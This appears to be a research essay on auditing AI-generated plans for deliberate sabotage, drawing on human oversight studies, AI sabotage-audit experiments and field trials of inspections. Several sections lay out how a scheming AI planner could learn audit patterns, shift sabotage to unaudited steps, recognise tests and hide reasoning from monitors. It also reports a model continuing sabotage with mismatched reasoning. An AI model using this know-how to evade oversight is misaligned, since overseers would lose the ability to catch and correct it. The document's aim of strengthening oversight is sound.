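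They missed so many flaws even though they rarely skipped checking. In 65 of the 71 cases, they went beyond the required checks, but some of these extra checks were much more useful than others. They tested a risk specific to the task in 40 cases and recognised the flaw in 30 of them (75%). In the other 31 cases, they mostly reran the supplied example, asked the agent to check its own work or relied on the required checks, and they fixed the flaw in only two.

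In one task, the code had to total a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

The gap between 75% and two in 31 probably overstates the benefit of targeted checks, because better programmers may be more likely to think of them. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the flaws, and beginners fixed 17%. In five of the 35 cases where a participant's test exposed the flaw, the participant didn't realise what the result meant.

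Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 cases where they left the flaw in place, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. An overseer's confidence in a step after auditing it is therefore weaker evidence that the step is sound than it seems.

Vigilance may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden flaws in tasks that came right after a visible failure by the agent. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed only one of 11. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. But an overseer auditing a mostly honest plan will see far more than one sound step in a row.

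The way an agent presents its work also affects what people notice, though better presentation has helped less than one might hope. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the second, participants judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. They caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's process, 52% with a text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different questions, which may explain some of the difference. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had looked reasonable, which suggests that an overview of the process can reassure people without helping them judge the answer.

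For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that listed the requirements and assumptions and linked them to the agent's log. They compared this display with the ordinary log. Participants who caught an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary log. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the ordinary log, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers in both conditions, and that the small gain in accuracy came from rejecting fewer right answers.

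The new display also made people who accepted a wrong answer more confident, raising their average from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements contributed to this. The ticks were based on the agent's own log, so a requirement wrongly logged as met still got a tick. An overseer who gives the planner a list of questions has the same problem, because a neatly completed form looks like evidence even if nobody has checked the answers.

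People did even worse when approving plans. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people supervised an agent on six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill. The agent used GPT-3.5, already an old model, and three of its six plans had flaws. Among participants who couldn't edit the plans, 3% to 21% distrusted a flawed plan, depending on the task and the group, while 81% to 97% trusted a sound one.

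The clearest flaw was in a plan that put two currency exchanges in one step, although the agent could carry out only one action per step. The plan failed every time for participants who couldn't edit it, yet only 11% of one group and 20% of another distrusted it. The other two flawed plans often produced the right result anyway, so trusting them was less of a mistake. Participants were also asked whether they trusted the plan, and people told to look for a flaw would probably find more.

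Letting people edit the plans raised the success rate for the currency exchanges from zero to between 10% and 13%, but on average it made the three plans that were already sound worse. An overseer who finds a step suspicious should therefore test any correction too.

### Deliberate sabotage and actions nobody can undo

Nobody designed the flaws in these studies to survive an audit. Other researchers have tested auditors on deliberate sabotage, using the code for nine machine-learning experiments. They made an unsabotaged version of each that reproduced the main finding, and one or two sabotaged versions that changed it. One of the original experiments showed that a model's preference for an animal can spread to another model through training on lists of numbers. The saboteur swapped the animals and cut the training data from 10,000 examples to 1,000, and the effect disappeared.

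Auditors received a paper and its code, with an even chance that the code was sabotaged. They estimated the probability of sabotage and proposed five fixes in order of preference.

| Auditor | Ranked a sabotaged version as more suspicious than an honest one | First fix was right | One of five fixes was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of three models | 77% | 42% | 53% |
| People with AI help, two hours each | 68% | 38% | 54% |

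Guessing would give 50% in the first column. Much stronger models have come out since and may do better. The people relied heavily on AI to understand the code, so their scores are weak evidence of how they would do alone.

These auditors had to search a whole codebase, which is harder than judging one chosen step. But they also had trouble judging whether a flaw was sabotage. Claude Opus 4.6 usually put the probability of sabotage below 50% even when it proposed the right fix, because it considered the flawed choice reasonable. Gemini, GPT-5.2 and the human auditors tended to be too suspicious, since honest research code also contains bugs and strange decisions.

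The auditors were better at fixing errors in code or mathematics than poor choices of data, settings or instructions. For code and mathematics errors, Gemini's five suggested fixes almost always included the right one. But for four of the sabotaged design choices, every auditor's list included the right fix less than 20% of the time. Training on 1,000 examples is also a design choice, and a planner could defend it as a way to save time. The overseer would have to repeat the training with more data to find out whether the choice mattered, which could use up much of the audit budget.

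If a step can't be undone, its flaw has to be caught before the step is carried out. Canale and Soulis tested live oversight in their simulated shop, where a supervising model reviewed each refund, cancellation, email or stock change before the agent carried it out. The supervisor could replace one action per run and wasn't told whether the run would otherwise succeed. Five supervising models each reviewed 62 runs that would otherwise have failed and 25 that would otherwise have succeeded.

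The supervisors stepped in on at least 59 of the 62 failing runs and on between one and eight of the good ones. The replacements they made raised the success rate on failing runs by only 31 to 46 percentage points. Supervisors could therefore recognize that a run was failing without knowing how to fix it, and some may have intervened without finding the mistake.

The researchers also gave four of these models the complete record of each failed run, told them the run had failed and asked for one correction. GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections raised the success rate by 45 points, compared with 31 when it supervised live. In live runs, it often intervened early and made the agent read another document, but the agent could still make the same mistake later. The other three models showed no clear difference between live supervision and correcting afterward.

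These runs contained honest mistakes, so they don't show how well the models would recognise sabotage. The test was harder than an audit in one respect, though, because an overseer who can block a refund doesn't have to work out the correct amount.

People may also notice more when they examine steps as they happen. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues had 16 people use an agent that let them inspect and change each action. They report that users found errors that a review of the finished spreadsheet would have missed. But this requires attention at every step, which the overseer of a long plan doesn't have.

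### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An explanation of a model's answer is *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached that answer. Researchers often test this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the answer changes to match it. If it does, but the model's written reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning has left out part of how the model reached its answer.

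*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which this happened frequently. It also cites evidence that models sometimes keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. But reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to do the task. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison, limited to one type of hint, in which three models trained to reason before answering were substantially more faithful than models without that training.

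These findings mostly concern reasoning that a model writes while working out an answer. When an overseer asks for an explanation, the planner has already chosen the step and no longer needs the reasons to do its work, so its reply is probably less faithful than the original reasoning. Training may also make explanations less faithful. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) argues that models learn to give reasons that human evaluators find acceptable, whether or not those reasons reflect what happened inside the model.

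The overseer should therefore ask for the planner's original reasoning, sealed with the plan, as well as a new explanation. Comparing the reasoning with the output can reveal mismatches that the output alone would not show. In a test by UK AISI, models took over research tasks in which earlier actions had already begun to undermine the work. Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, and in most of those its reasoning didn't match its output. But a planner that expects the overseer to read its reasoning may leave out the incriminating parts.

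The overseer can also test a stated reason directly. *Position* (2026) describes changing the factor that a model called decisive and checking whether its behaviour changes. If the planner says it chose a supplier for its fast delivery, the overseer can give a fresh copy the same task with the delivery times reversed. If the copy repeatedly chooses the same supplier, delivery speed probably wasn't the reason. A planner that recognises the test could switch suppliers to make its explanation look true, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure.

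How confident the planner sounds is much less useful. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, hid answers it knew and gave wrong ones. One detector used only the probabilities the model assigned to its output. When the model was unsure of its wrong answer, this detector distinguished hidden answers from honest ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. When the model gave its wrong answer confidently, the score fell to 0.68. A detector that used the model's internal activity stayed near 0.95. The experiment covered only one model, and an overseer who buys access to a planner from another company usually can't see its internal activity.

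An overseer can sometimes decide whether to approve a step without knowing the planner's real reason for it. If the narrower file permission works, it is safer than the broad one, whatever the planner's reason was. The real reason matters more for deciding how much to trust the unaudited steps.

### Questions the planner did not expect

Investigators sometimes ask suspects questions they are unlikely to have prepared for. The theory is that a liar has to invent an answer, which takes more mental effort than remembering one, so the answer should be less detailed or less consistent.

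Evidence that this helps an interviewer is weak. In *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews* (Parkhouse and Ormerod, 2018), 60 students ran an errand that involved fetching boxes from a building across campus, and 60 others only pretended to have done it. Ten trained interviewers asked some of the students only predictable questions. They asked other students how they had planned the errand, or about details of time and place, such as where the boxes stood in relation to the door.

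| Type of question | Liars identified | Truth-tellers believed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 20% | 75% | 48% |
| About planning | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| About time and place | 55% | 75% | 65% |

Even the 65% in the last row wasn't reliably better than guessing, because each row covers only 20 liars and 20 truth-tellers. But people who later read the transcripts judged more accurately when the interview included unexpected questions, so an overseer may do better to study the answers afterwards than to react to them immediately.

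Earlier research had suggested a larger benefit. Parkhouse and Ormerod cite an analysis of many studies that found 71% accuracy for techniques meant to make lying harder, compared with 56% for ordinary interviews. Critics pointed out that the analysis combined human judgements with statistical analyses of transcripts. When they separated the two, people were right 62% of the time and the statistical analyses 78%.

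Bogaard, van der Mark and Meijer (2019), in *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions*, tested lies about future plans, which is closer to the overseer's problem. Students planned to install a program on a university computer. Half were to install harmless presentation software, and the others were to install a virus and prepare a cover story about the presentation software. An interviewer stopped them before they could install anything. In 75 usable interviews, unexpected questions about planning produced longer answers, but liars and truth-tellers did not differ reliably in detail or plausibility, and if anything the liars gave more detail.

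There is even less reason to expect surprise alone to expose an AI planner. The theory depends on people finding it hard to invent things under pressure, whereas a language model can produce any number of fluent details. A program might find patterns that people can't. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes a detector that asks a model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after a possible lie and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of its answers. But the detector must be trained separately for each model on examples of lies and honest answers, which an overseer may not have.

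Unexpected requests still help if the overseer can check the answers. If the planner can predict that the overseer will always ask for test results, it can prepare convincing ones and neglect everything else. If the overseer might instead ask which version of a library the test used, or which files the program opened, the planner needs a consistent record of much more of its work. The overseer can then catch a false answer by comparing it with the sealed records or the actual files.

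The overseer can also ask several saved copies of the planner the same unexpected question, as in debates between AI systems. Parkhouse and Ormerod describe a study in which pairs of people lied about having had lunch together. The lying pairs' accounts were less consistent than those of honest pairs, but only when the questions were about details such as where they sat.

### Fewer careful audits or more quick ones

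If a plan has one flaw and the overseer picks steps at random, the chance of catching the flaw is proportional to the number of audits times the recognition rate. An overseer with a fixed amount of time should therefore choose the kind of audit with the highest recognition rate per minute. Another minute on a step is worthwhile as long as it raises the recognition rate by more than the average minute so far. Very short audits allow many more draws but can be a poor use of time, because the first few minutes may add almost nothing to the recognition rate while the overseer works out what the step does.

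In the Python study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden flaw and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. If these were the lengths of a careful audit and a quick one, 54 minutes would be enough for five careful audits or nine quick ones. If auditors recognised 75% of flaws in careful audits, as participants did with targeted checks, the catch probability would be 9.4%. Quick audits would need a recognition rate of about 42% to match that. At the success rate of the untargeted checks, two in 31, their catch probability would be 1.5%.

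This comparison is rough because the untargeted checks weren't always the quick ones, and participants who caught a flaw also spent some of their time fixing it. An overseer who only has to reject a step could finish sooner, which would make the case for careful audits even stronger.

Timings should come from sound steps, because most of the steps an overseer audits will be sound. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study, participants were quickest with the text linked to screenshots when the answer was wrong, at 294 seconds on average, but slowest with it when the answer was right. The last column below treats each answer as one step of the 40-step plan and assumes that the plan has one flaw.

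| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Average time on right answers | Audits per hour | Catch probability per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 320 s | 11.3 | 11.0% |
| Text with screenshots | 52% | 574 s | 6.3 | 8.2% |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 492 s | 7.3 | 11.9% |

The flowchart does almost as well as the list of requirements, despite a much lower recognition rate, because people using it finished sooner. These exact results aren't a good basis for choosing a summary, since each completion time in the table comes from 12 people answering one question.

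Careful audits have a further advantage when the overseer concentrates on a few serious steps. The five careful audits with a 75% recognition rate and the nine quick ones with 42% are about equally good under a random draw. Suppose, however, that the planner knows the selection rule and sabotages one step to do the most expected harm. If the overseer uses all five careful audits on the eight serious steps, the expected harm is 5.3 points. Auditing each serious step once with eight quick audits leaves 5.8 points. Using the ninth to recheck one of those steps, chosen at random, lowers this only to about 5.5, even if the second look is independent of the first. Once the overseer is sure to audit every serious step, faster auditing only allows repeat audits, which may miss the same flaw for the same reason.

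Quick audits make more sense when a simple test can settle the matter. Comparing an email's recipients with an approved list takes seconds and may be more reliable than reading an explanation for ten minutes. The overseer can begin every audit with such checks and spend the remaining time on questions the checks can't settle.

To choose between careful and quick audits, the overseer needs an estimate of its own recognition rate. It can get one by having a colleague plant flaws in practice plans, then auditing both sound and flawed steps and timing each audit. If the overseer recognises 18 of 30 planted flaws, the estimate is 60%, but the true rate for flaws of that kind could plausibly be from about 42% to 75%. The kinds of flaws planted matter at least as much as how many there are. In the Python study, participants fixed the hidden flaw 75% of the time in the easiest task and 8% in the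 hardest, and a capable saboteur would try to plant the harder kind.

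## When the audited party learns the pattern

The calculations so far assumed that the planner fully knew the selection rule from the start. Real opponents have to discover the rule, usually from the audits themselves, which also show them what auditors overlook. The best evidence on how they adapt comes from experiments with people, including accountants, fish vendors and drunk drivers. Some of this evidence applies to AI planners, which can learn in ways that people can't but can also be made to forget.

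### Auditors and managers in the laboratory

In a 2011 experiment that Bowlin describes in *Risk-Based Auditing, Strategic Prompts, and Auditor Sensitivity to the Strategic Risk of Fraud*, participants played auditors and company managers in a simplified game. Some accounts were likely to be wrong regardless of what the managers chose, and others looked safe. The auditors concentrated on the error-prone accounts, and the managers responded by tampering more often with the safe-looking ones.

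Bowlin then asked some auditors to predict what managers expected them to do and how the managers would respond. These auditors devoted more resources to the low-risk accounts, whether their budget was large or small. An earlier version of the study, *Can strategic reasoning prompts improve auditors' sensitivity to fraud risk?*, found that the question made auditors use more resources overall, and that almost all of the increase went to low-risk accounts. An overseer who already uses all five audits can't add more, and would have to give up auditing a serious step to audit an ordinary one.

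A human overseer can make the same mistake as these auditors, and can ask the same question before choosing a selection rule. An AI planner can respond as the managers did if it can tell which of its steps look risky, and a capable planner usually can.

An overseer might also tell the planner that it thinks this way. Utah State University's *New Study Finds Audit “Signals” Can Deter Fraud Before It Happens* (2025) summarises a study by Sealy and Simon of how managers respond to an auditor's reputation. Managers who knew that auditors anticipated their incentives saw a greater risk of getting caught, and were less likely to commit fraud, than managers who expected a repeat of last year's audit. According to the University of Alabama's *Auditors can prevent fraud just by tipping their hand*, auditors could deter fraud by considering how managers might manipulate the accounts, without also anticipating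 how managers would react to the audit.

The remaining fraud was probably harder to find. The University of Alabama reports that managers who still committed fraud put more effort into hiding it, while Utah State University reports only that managers expected to do so. The added concealment is therefore less certain than the deterrence.

The announcement can be worthwhile even if concealment improves. Suppose 100 of 1,000 40-step plans contain one sabotaged step, and the overseer audits five random steps in each plan and recognises 60% of the flaws it sees. On average, it catches 7.5 of the sabotaged plans and lets 92.5 through. Now suppose an announcement cuts the number of sabotaged plans to 60 but lowers the recognition rate to 40%. The overseer then catches three on average, and 57 get through instead of 92.5. Catches fall by 60% but sabotage falls by 40%, so an overseer who judged the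 announcement by the drop in catches would overestimate its effect.

### Inspections in Chilean fish markets

The most detailed evidence on adaptation comes from a field trial reported in *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022). Chile bans the sale of hake, a badly overfished species, every September while it breeds. In 2015 the national fisheries agency let the researchers randomise how its inspectors enforced the ban. The inspectors, who did not know about the study, searched fish stalls in street markets, confiscated illegal hake and fined the vendor $200, about two weeks' earnings.

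Vendors work in groups called circuits, which set up in different markets on different days of the week. Inspectors visited 83 of the trial's 106 circuits. In 39 of these, they kept to a fixed schedule, such as Monday and Wednesday at nine. In the other 44, the researchers varied the days at random. Of the same 83 circuits, 49 received one visit a week and 34 received two.

The researchers measured sales by sending 29 mystery shoppers to try to buy hake. Most were women between 40 and 50, like the markets' usual customers. They made about 900 visits in September without knowing which markets had inspections, and asked for hake even when none was on display.

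This mattered because vendors had found two ways around the inspectors. Some kept the hake out of sight, often in a cooler behind the price board. Others put it on ice and claimed to have bought it in August, before the ban. Selling it was still illegal, but inspectors were much less likely to fine vendors who made this claim. Many vendors admitted to the shoppers that the "frozen" fish was fresh.

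Inspections alone made stalls 17.8 percentage points less likely to sell fresh hake openly. When hidden and "frozen" hake were also counted, the reduction was 13.0 points, which was not statistically significant. These figures are averages, and the effect differed greatly between inspection schedules.

| Type of inspection | Change in the chance that a stall sold any hake |
|---|---|
| Predictable schedule | −6.0 points |
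| Unpredictable schedule | −19.2 points |
| Two visits a week | −7.0 points |
| One visit a week | −16.2 points |

These reductions are relative to markets without inspections, where sales also fell during the month. The difference between predictable and unpredictable schedules is statistically significant (p = 0.036), which is good reason to vary the timing of audits. The trial gives only weak evidence for holding fewer audits, because the difference between one visit and two is not significant (p = 0.28).

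The pattern over time is consistent with vendors learning. Hiding and freezing were rare in early September. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected circuits did one or the other, and after four visits almost all did. Vendors also sold more in markets where they had not met an inspector than in markets where they had. However, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak had not specified the tests of learning in advance, and the agency chose which markets within a circuit to visit, so this evidence is weaker than the comparison of schedules.

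### How each visit teaches evasion

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain these results with a model in which a visit has two opposite effects. It makes the vendor expect more visits, which discourages selling, but it also teaches the vendor how inspectors search. Let v be the value of selling hake, F the fine, θ the vendor's estimate of the chance of a visit, c the cost of hiding the fish and g the chance that hiding it avoids the fine. Then

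gain from selling openly = v − θF

gain from selling hidden fish = v − θ(1 − g)F − c.

The vendor chooses the larger of the two, or sells no hake if both are negative. Every visit can raise θ but also raises g.

Suppose v is 1, F is 18 and c is 0.1, which are typical values in their simulations. A vendor who doesn't know how to hide fish stops selling once θ exceeds 1/18, or 5.6%. A vendor whose hiding place works 70% of the time stops only when θ exceeds 0.9/5.4, or 16.7%, so deterring this vendor takes three times the inspection rate.

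In the simulations, frequent inspections work better than infrequent ones at first, because vendors quickly realise that inspectors are active. They then work worse for a while, because vendors also learn to evade them sooner. In the long run they work better again, because vendors eventually learn all they can at either rate. The model therefore supports less frequent inspections only over a limited period, such as a month-long ban.

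With the same numbers, an inspector who has too few visits to deter sales everywhere should not spread them evenly. If the agency can visit each of two markets with a probability of 20%, it deters sales in both. With half that capacity, a 10% chance of a visit to each market deters sales in neither, but a 20% chance of a visit to one market stops sales there. An overseer with too few audits to deter sabotage at every step has a similar reason to favour the serious steps.

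When an overseer audits an AI-generated plan, the vendor's estimate of θ corresponds to the planner's information about the hit probability, and g corresponds to how often the planner can get a flaw past an auditor. Choosing steps at random protects the hit probability but doesn't stop the planner from learning which flaws auditors miss.

In some areas, the trial also tested a campaign in which the agency used letters, flyers and posters to ask shoppers not to buy hake during the ban. The campaign reduced sales by 13.1 points, about the same as inspections, and no vendor exposed only to the campaign hid or froze fish. It made illegal sales less worthwhile, so it didn't depend on catching vendors. An overseer can similarly restrict what each step is allowed to do, so that successful sabotage achieves less.

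### Police checkpoints in Rajasthan

*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of a crackdown on drunk driving in the Indian state of Rajasthan, where the audited party, drivers, could avoid checks by changing location. Local police chiefs named the three best places to catch drunk drivers. Some stations always set up their checkpoint at the best place on the best day of the week, while others rotated among the three places on random days. These stations ran one to three checkpoints a week, and a control group ran almost none.

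Across both kinds of station, accidents at night fell by 17% and deaths by 25% during the crackdown and the following three months. Rotating checkpoints reduced accidents by 35% and deaths by 36%, while fixed checkpoints had no significant effect on either. The difference between the two strategies is statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths.

The number of drivers caught would have been a misleading measure of success. At fixed checkpoints, police caught about 0.1 fewer drunk drivers per checkpoint each week, against an overall average of about 1.3. Accidents hardly changed, and drivers were probably taking other roads rather than driving drunk less often. At rotating checkpoints, the number caught stayed almost steady. Similarly, if an overseer always audits the same kind of step and finds fewer flaws over time, the plans may have improved, or the flaws may have moved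 to steps that aren't audited.

However, drivers didn't simply move to the nearest unchecked road. After the crackdown, every station was due to hold one final checkpoint at its second-best location. At stations that had rotated their checkpoints, police caught 63% fewer drunk drivers at this location than in the control group. At stations that had kept their checkpoints at a different location, police still caught about a third fewer, although that estimate is uncertain. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that drivers who met a checkpoint on one road suspected that other roads were risky too. Auditing one group of steps may likewise deter sabotage in another, as long as the planner is unsure where the overseer will look next.

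The researchers also fitted a model of how drivers learn and used it to search for the best way to use 20 checkpoints. For drivers who start with little idea of what the police are doing, the best plan spreads the checkpoints over 100 days and puts 40% on the main road. For drivers who know the policy well but not when a crackdown will start, the best plan lasts only 20 days and puts 90% on the main road. Both plans keep some checkpoints on the other two roads, because drivers would otherwise learn that those roads had none. The estimates behind these simulations are imprecise, so the exact shares matter less than the finding that every road should get some checkpoints.

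### When inspectors' own targeting did better

Random checks did much worse in a trial of pollution inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat. In the design described in J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 481 of 960 heavily polluting plants received extra inspections. Each of the 481 was guaranteed one in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter. The regulator could not choose which of these plants received the extra visits.

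In a trial by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), the treatment roughly doubled the number of inspections, but compliance rose only slightly. The random inspections caught fewer extreme violators than those the regulator chose. When the regulator made its own choices, it inspected half the plants less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. In simulations based on the trial, targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure depends on the researchers' model, because the trial did not compare extra targeted inspections with extra random ones.

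The contrast with the fish markets probably comes from what the audited party could change. A vendor can sell hake on another day, and a driver can take another road. A factory with old equipment can't easily shift its pollution to a cleaner factory, so the regulator's knowledge of which plants are dirty stays useful even when the owners know they are targets. Duflo and colleagues judged that knowledge to be poor, but targeting based on it still beat random selection.

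Honest mistakes in a plan are like the factory case. A planner that often mishandles dates will keep doing so whether or not the overseer checks them, so an overseer with a good record of past errors should use it to choose most of the audits. Deliberate sabotage is like the hake case, because the planner can usually move it to a step the overseer doesn't check. An overseer who doesn't know which problem it has needs both audits based on past errors and audits the planner can't predict.

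### How an AI planner could learn the pattern

A vendor learned the audit pattern from visits to the stall and perhaps from neighbours. An AI planner could learn it from training, memory or shared records, and the overseer can block each of these in different ways.

Training is the hardest to block if the developer uses audit results as rewards. Under the three–two split, for example, training would penalise a flaw in a serious step almost eight times as often as one in an ordinary step. This could push sabotage towards ordinary steps without the model representing the rule. Training would also favour flaws that auditors fail to recognise. The developer can avoid this by not training on audits, but then loses a way to correct honest errors. A compromise is to keep one kind of audit out of training. If those audits start to find many more flaws than the others, the model has probably learned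 to satisfy particular auditors.

An agent that writes many plans and keeps notes may need very few examples to learn the audit pattern. Under the three–two split, at least three of the five audits always fall on serious steps. Under an even draw, that happens only 4.6% of the time, and in two plans running 0.2% of the time. A planner that knows which steps look serious could tell the two rules apart after seeing the audits of two plans. Unlike a fish vendor, though, an AI planner can start each plan from a saved copy with no record of earlier audits.

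Shared records can undo that precaution. A fresh copy may still find old audit reports in the project's files, reviewers' comments in the code, or a published description of the audit policy. In Chile, about 4% of vendors in uninspected markets within ten kilometres of an inspected circuit hid or froze their hake, compared with none in markets farther away. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak take this as a sign that news of the inspections had spread. Copies of one model working for the same company could share much more, including the exact tests that auditors run.

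A planner might also recognise an audit as it happens. Developers and government testers reported in 2026 that the strongest models often suspect they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of how a model will behave in real work. This is a serious problem for staged tests, in which researchers give a model an invented task and watch for sabotage. It is less serious for random audits of real plans, because the overseer draws the steps only after the planner has sealed the plan, so the planner cannot detect an audit while writing a step. But the planner may still be able to tell an important plan from a routine one, and it can recognise an explanation request when one arrives.

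### Auditing the same planner many times

An overseer that audits one planner repeatedly should keep some chance of auditing every group of steps. If it never audits ordinary steps, it will never catch sabotage in them. If it audits four random serious steps and one random ordinary step per plan, each ordinary step has a 3.1% chance of being audited. That is weak protection for a single plan, but if the planner sabotages one ordinary step in every plan and the overseer always recognizes sabotage in a step it audits, it has an even chance of catching the planner within 22 plans.

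The overseer can also use the random audits to check whether the flags still work. If flaws become rarer among flagged steps and more common in the random draws from the other steps, the planner may have moved its sabotage. The overseer has to log these draws separately, since the comparison becomes unreliable if an auditor replaces a dull random step with a more interesting one. It should also log scheduled audits that nobody carried out. Surveyors in Rajasthan found that police held only about 63% of scheduled checkpoints.

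Changing the selection rule from plan to plan can help, but only if the planner can't predict the change. Suppose the overseer audits five serious steps in half its plans and five drawn evenly from all 40 steps in the other half. Assume that the overseer recognises every flaw in the steps it audits, and that the planner knows the policy, sabotages one step in each plan and faces no penalty. If the two rules strictly alternate, the planner sabotages an ordinary step when the overseer will audit serious steps and a serious step when it will draw from all 40, and the average harm is 6.88 points. If the overseer chooses the rule by tossing a coin after the plan is final, the planner does best to sabotage a serious step every time, and the expected harm falls to 6.25 points.

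The coin toss does no better than one fixed rule with the same average audit probabilities, and the equalising rule would let through only 4.86 points. Once a planner has worked out those probabilities, learning which rules produced them doesn't help it. It is therefore more useful to vary how steps are audited than how they are selected. An overseer can change the tests, the questions and the people who do the checking, so that a planner that learns to get past one auditor may still be caught by the next.

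The overseer can also limit what the planner learns from each audit. Suppose every audit the planner observes lowers the recognition rate for later plans by 2% of its current value, starting from 60%. If each plan has one flaw, five random audits catch it 7.5% of the time in the first plan, and two catch it 3% of the time. But five audits per plan lower the recognition rate faster, and from the 17th plan on, an overseer who had run two per plan from the start would catch more flaws per plan than one who had run five. Over the first 20 plans, five audits per plan still catch more flaws in total, 0.68 on average compared with 0.42. If the planner learned nothing from the audits, five per plan would catch 1.5.

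An overseer can hide its checks more easily than a fish inspector, who has to open the cooler in front of the vendor. The overseer can run tests without telling the planner, or question a copy of the planner and then discard the copy. It can also ask for explanations of 15 steps and closely examine only five. The other ten requests use some of the planner's computing time but take the overseer almost no effort, and the planner can't tell which answers the overseer checked.

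Some disclosure is unavoidable or useful. Rejecting a plan reveals that an auditor found something, and a planner that is never told about its honest errors will repeat them. The overseer can publish the audit odds and penalties as a deterrent while keeping the particular tests secret. It can also report errors without explaining how it found them.

### What a detected flaw should trigger

The overseer should decide how to respond to a flaw before it finds one. Once a plan is nearly ready and people are waiting for it, the overseer is strongly tempted to fix the one bad step and approve the rest.

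Repairing only the flaws an audit finds barely penalizes sabotage. Under an even draw, a planner that expects rejection for any flaw does best by sabotaging six serious steps, for an expected harm of 25.4 points. If the overseer only makes repairs, the same six steps do 52.5 points of harm, and the planner has no reason to stop at six.

Since the overseer often can't tell whether a flaw was deliberate, it is more practical to base the response on how much harm the flaw could have done, and to treat a false record as serious in its own right. One possible policy is:

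| What the audit finds | Response to this plan | Response to earlier plans |
|---|---|---|
| The planner can't support a step with evidence | Count the step as failed and send the plan back | None, unless it keeps happening |
| A flaw that could do limited, repairable harm | Reject the plan and audit the revised version from scratch | Search them for the same flaw |
| A flaw that could do severe or lasting harm, or a false record | Reject the plan and have a different system write a new one | Audit them again, more closely |

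After revising the plan, the planner seals it, and the overseer draws a new sample from all 40 steps. If steps that passed the first audit were exempt from the second, the planner could move its sabotage into them. The overseer also needs to limit resubmissions, because a planner that can keep trying will eventually get a flawed plan past a sample of five steps.

An overseer can benefit from auditing more steps of a plan it has already rejected, even though the rejection is final. The extra audits can show whether the flaw was isolated and whether other steps depend on the same trick. The planner should not see the results.

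Once an overseer has caught a planner sabotaging a plan, clean results from earlier audits are a poor reason to leave the earlier plans alone. Suppose the overseer finds deliberate sabotage in the 20th plan after 19 clean audits. Before any audits, it thought the planner was equally likely to sabotage every plan or one plan in 100 at random. Each audit has a 14.5% chance of catching at least one of the two flaws in a sabotaged plan. The 19 clean audits are evidence for the rare saboteur, because a planner that sabotaged every plan would pass them all only about 5% of the time. But the discovery in the 20th plan is stronger evidence for constant sabotage, because a rare saboteur has only about a 0.15% chance of being caught in any given plan. The overseer should now be about 84% confident that the planner sabotaged every plan, including the 19 that passed.

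The overseer can't audit all 19 in full, but it now knows which trick to look for. If it can write a program that detects the trick, it can run the program on every step of every sealed plan without using any audits. The closer audits should begin with plans whose effects are still spreading, such as those that granted permissions still in force or produced data that other work relies on.
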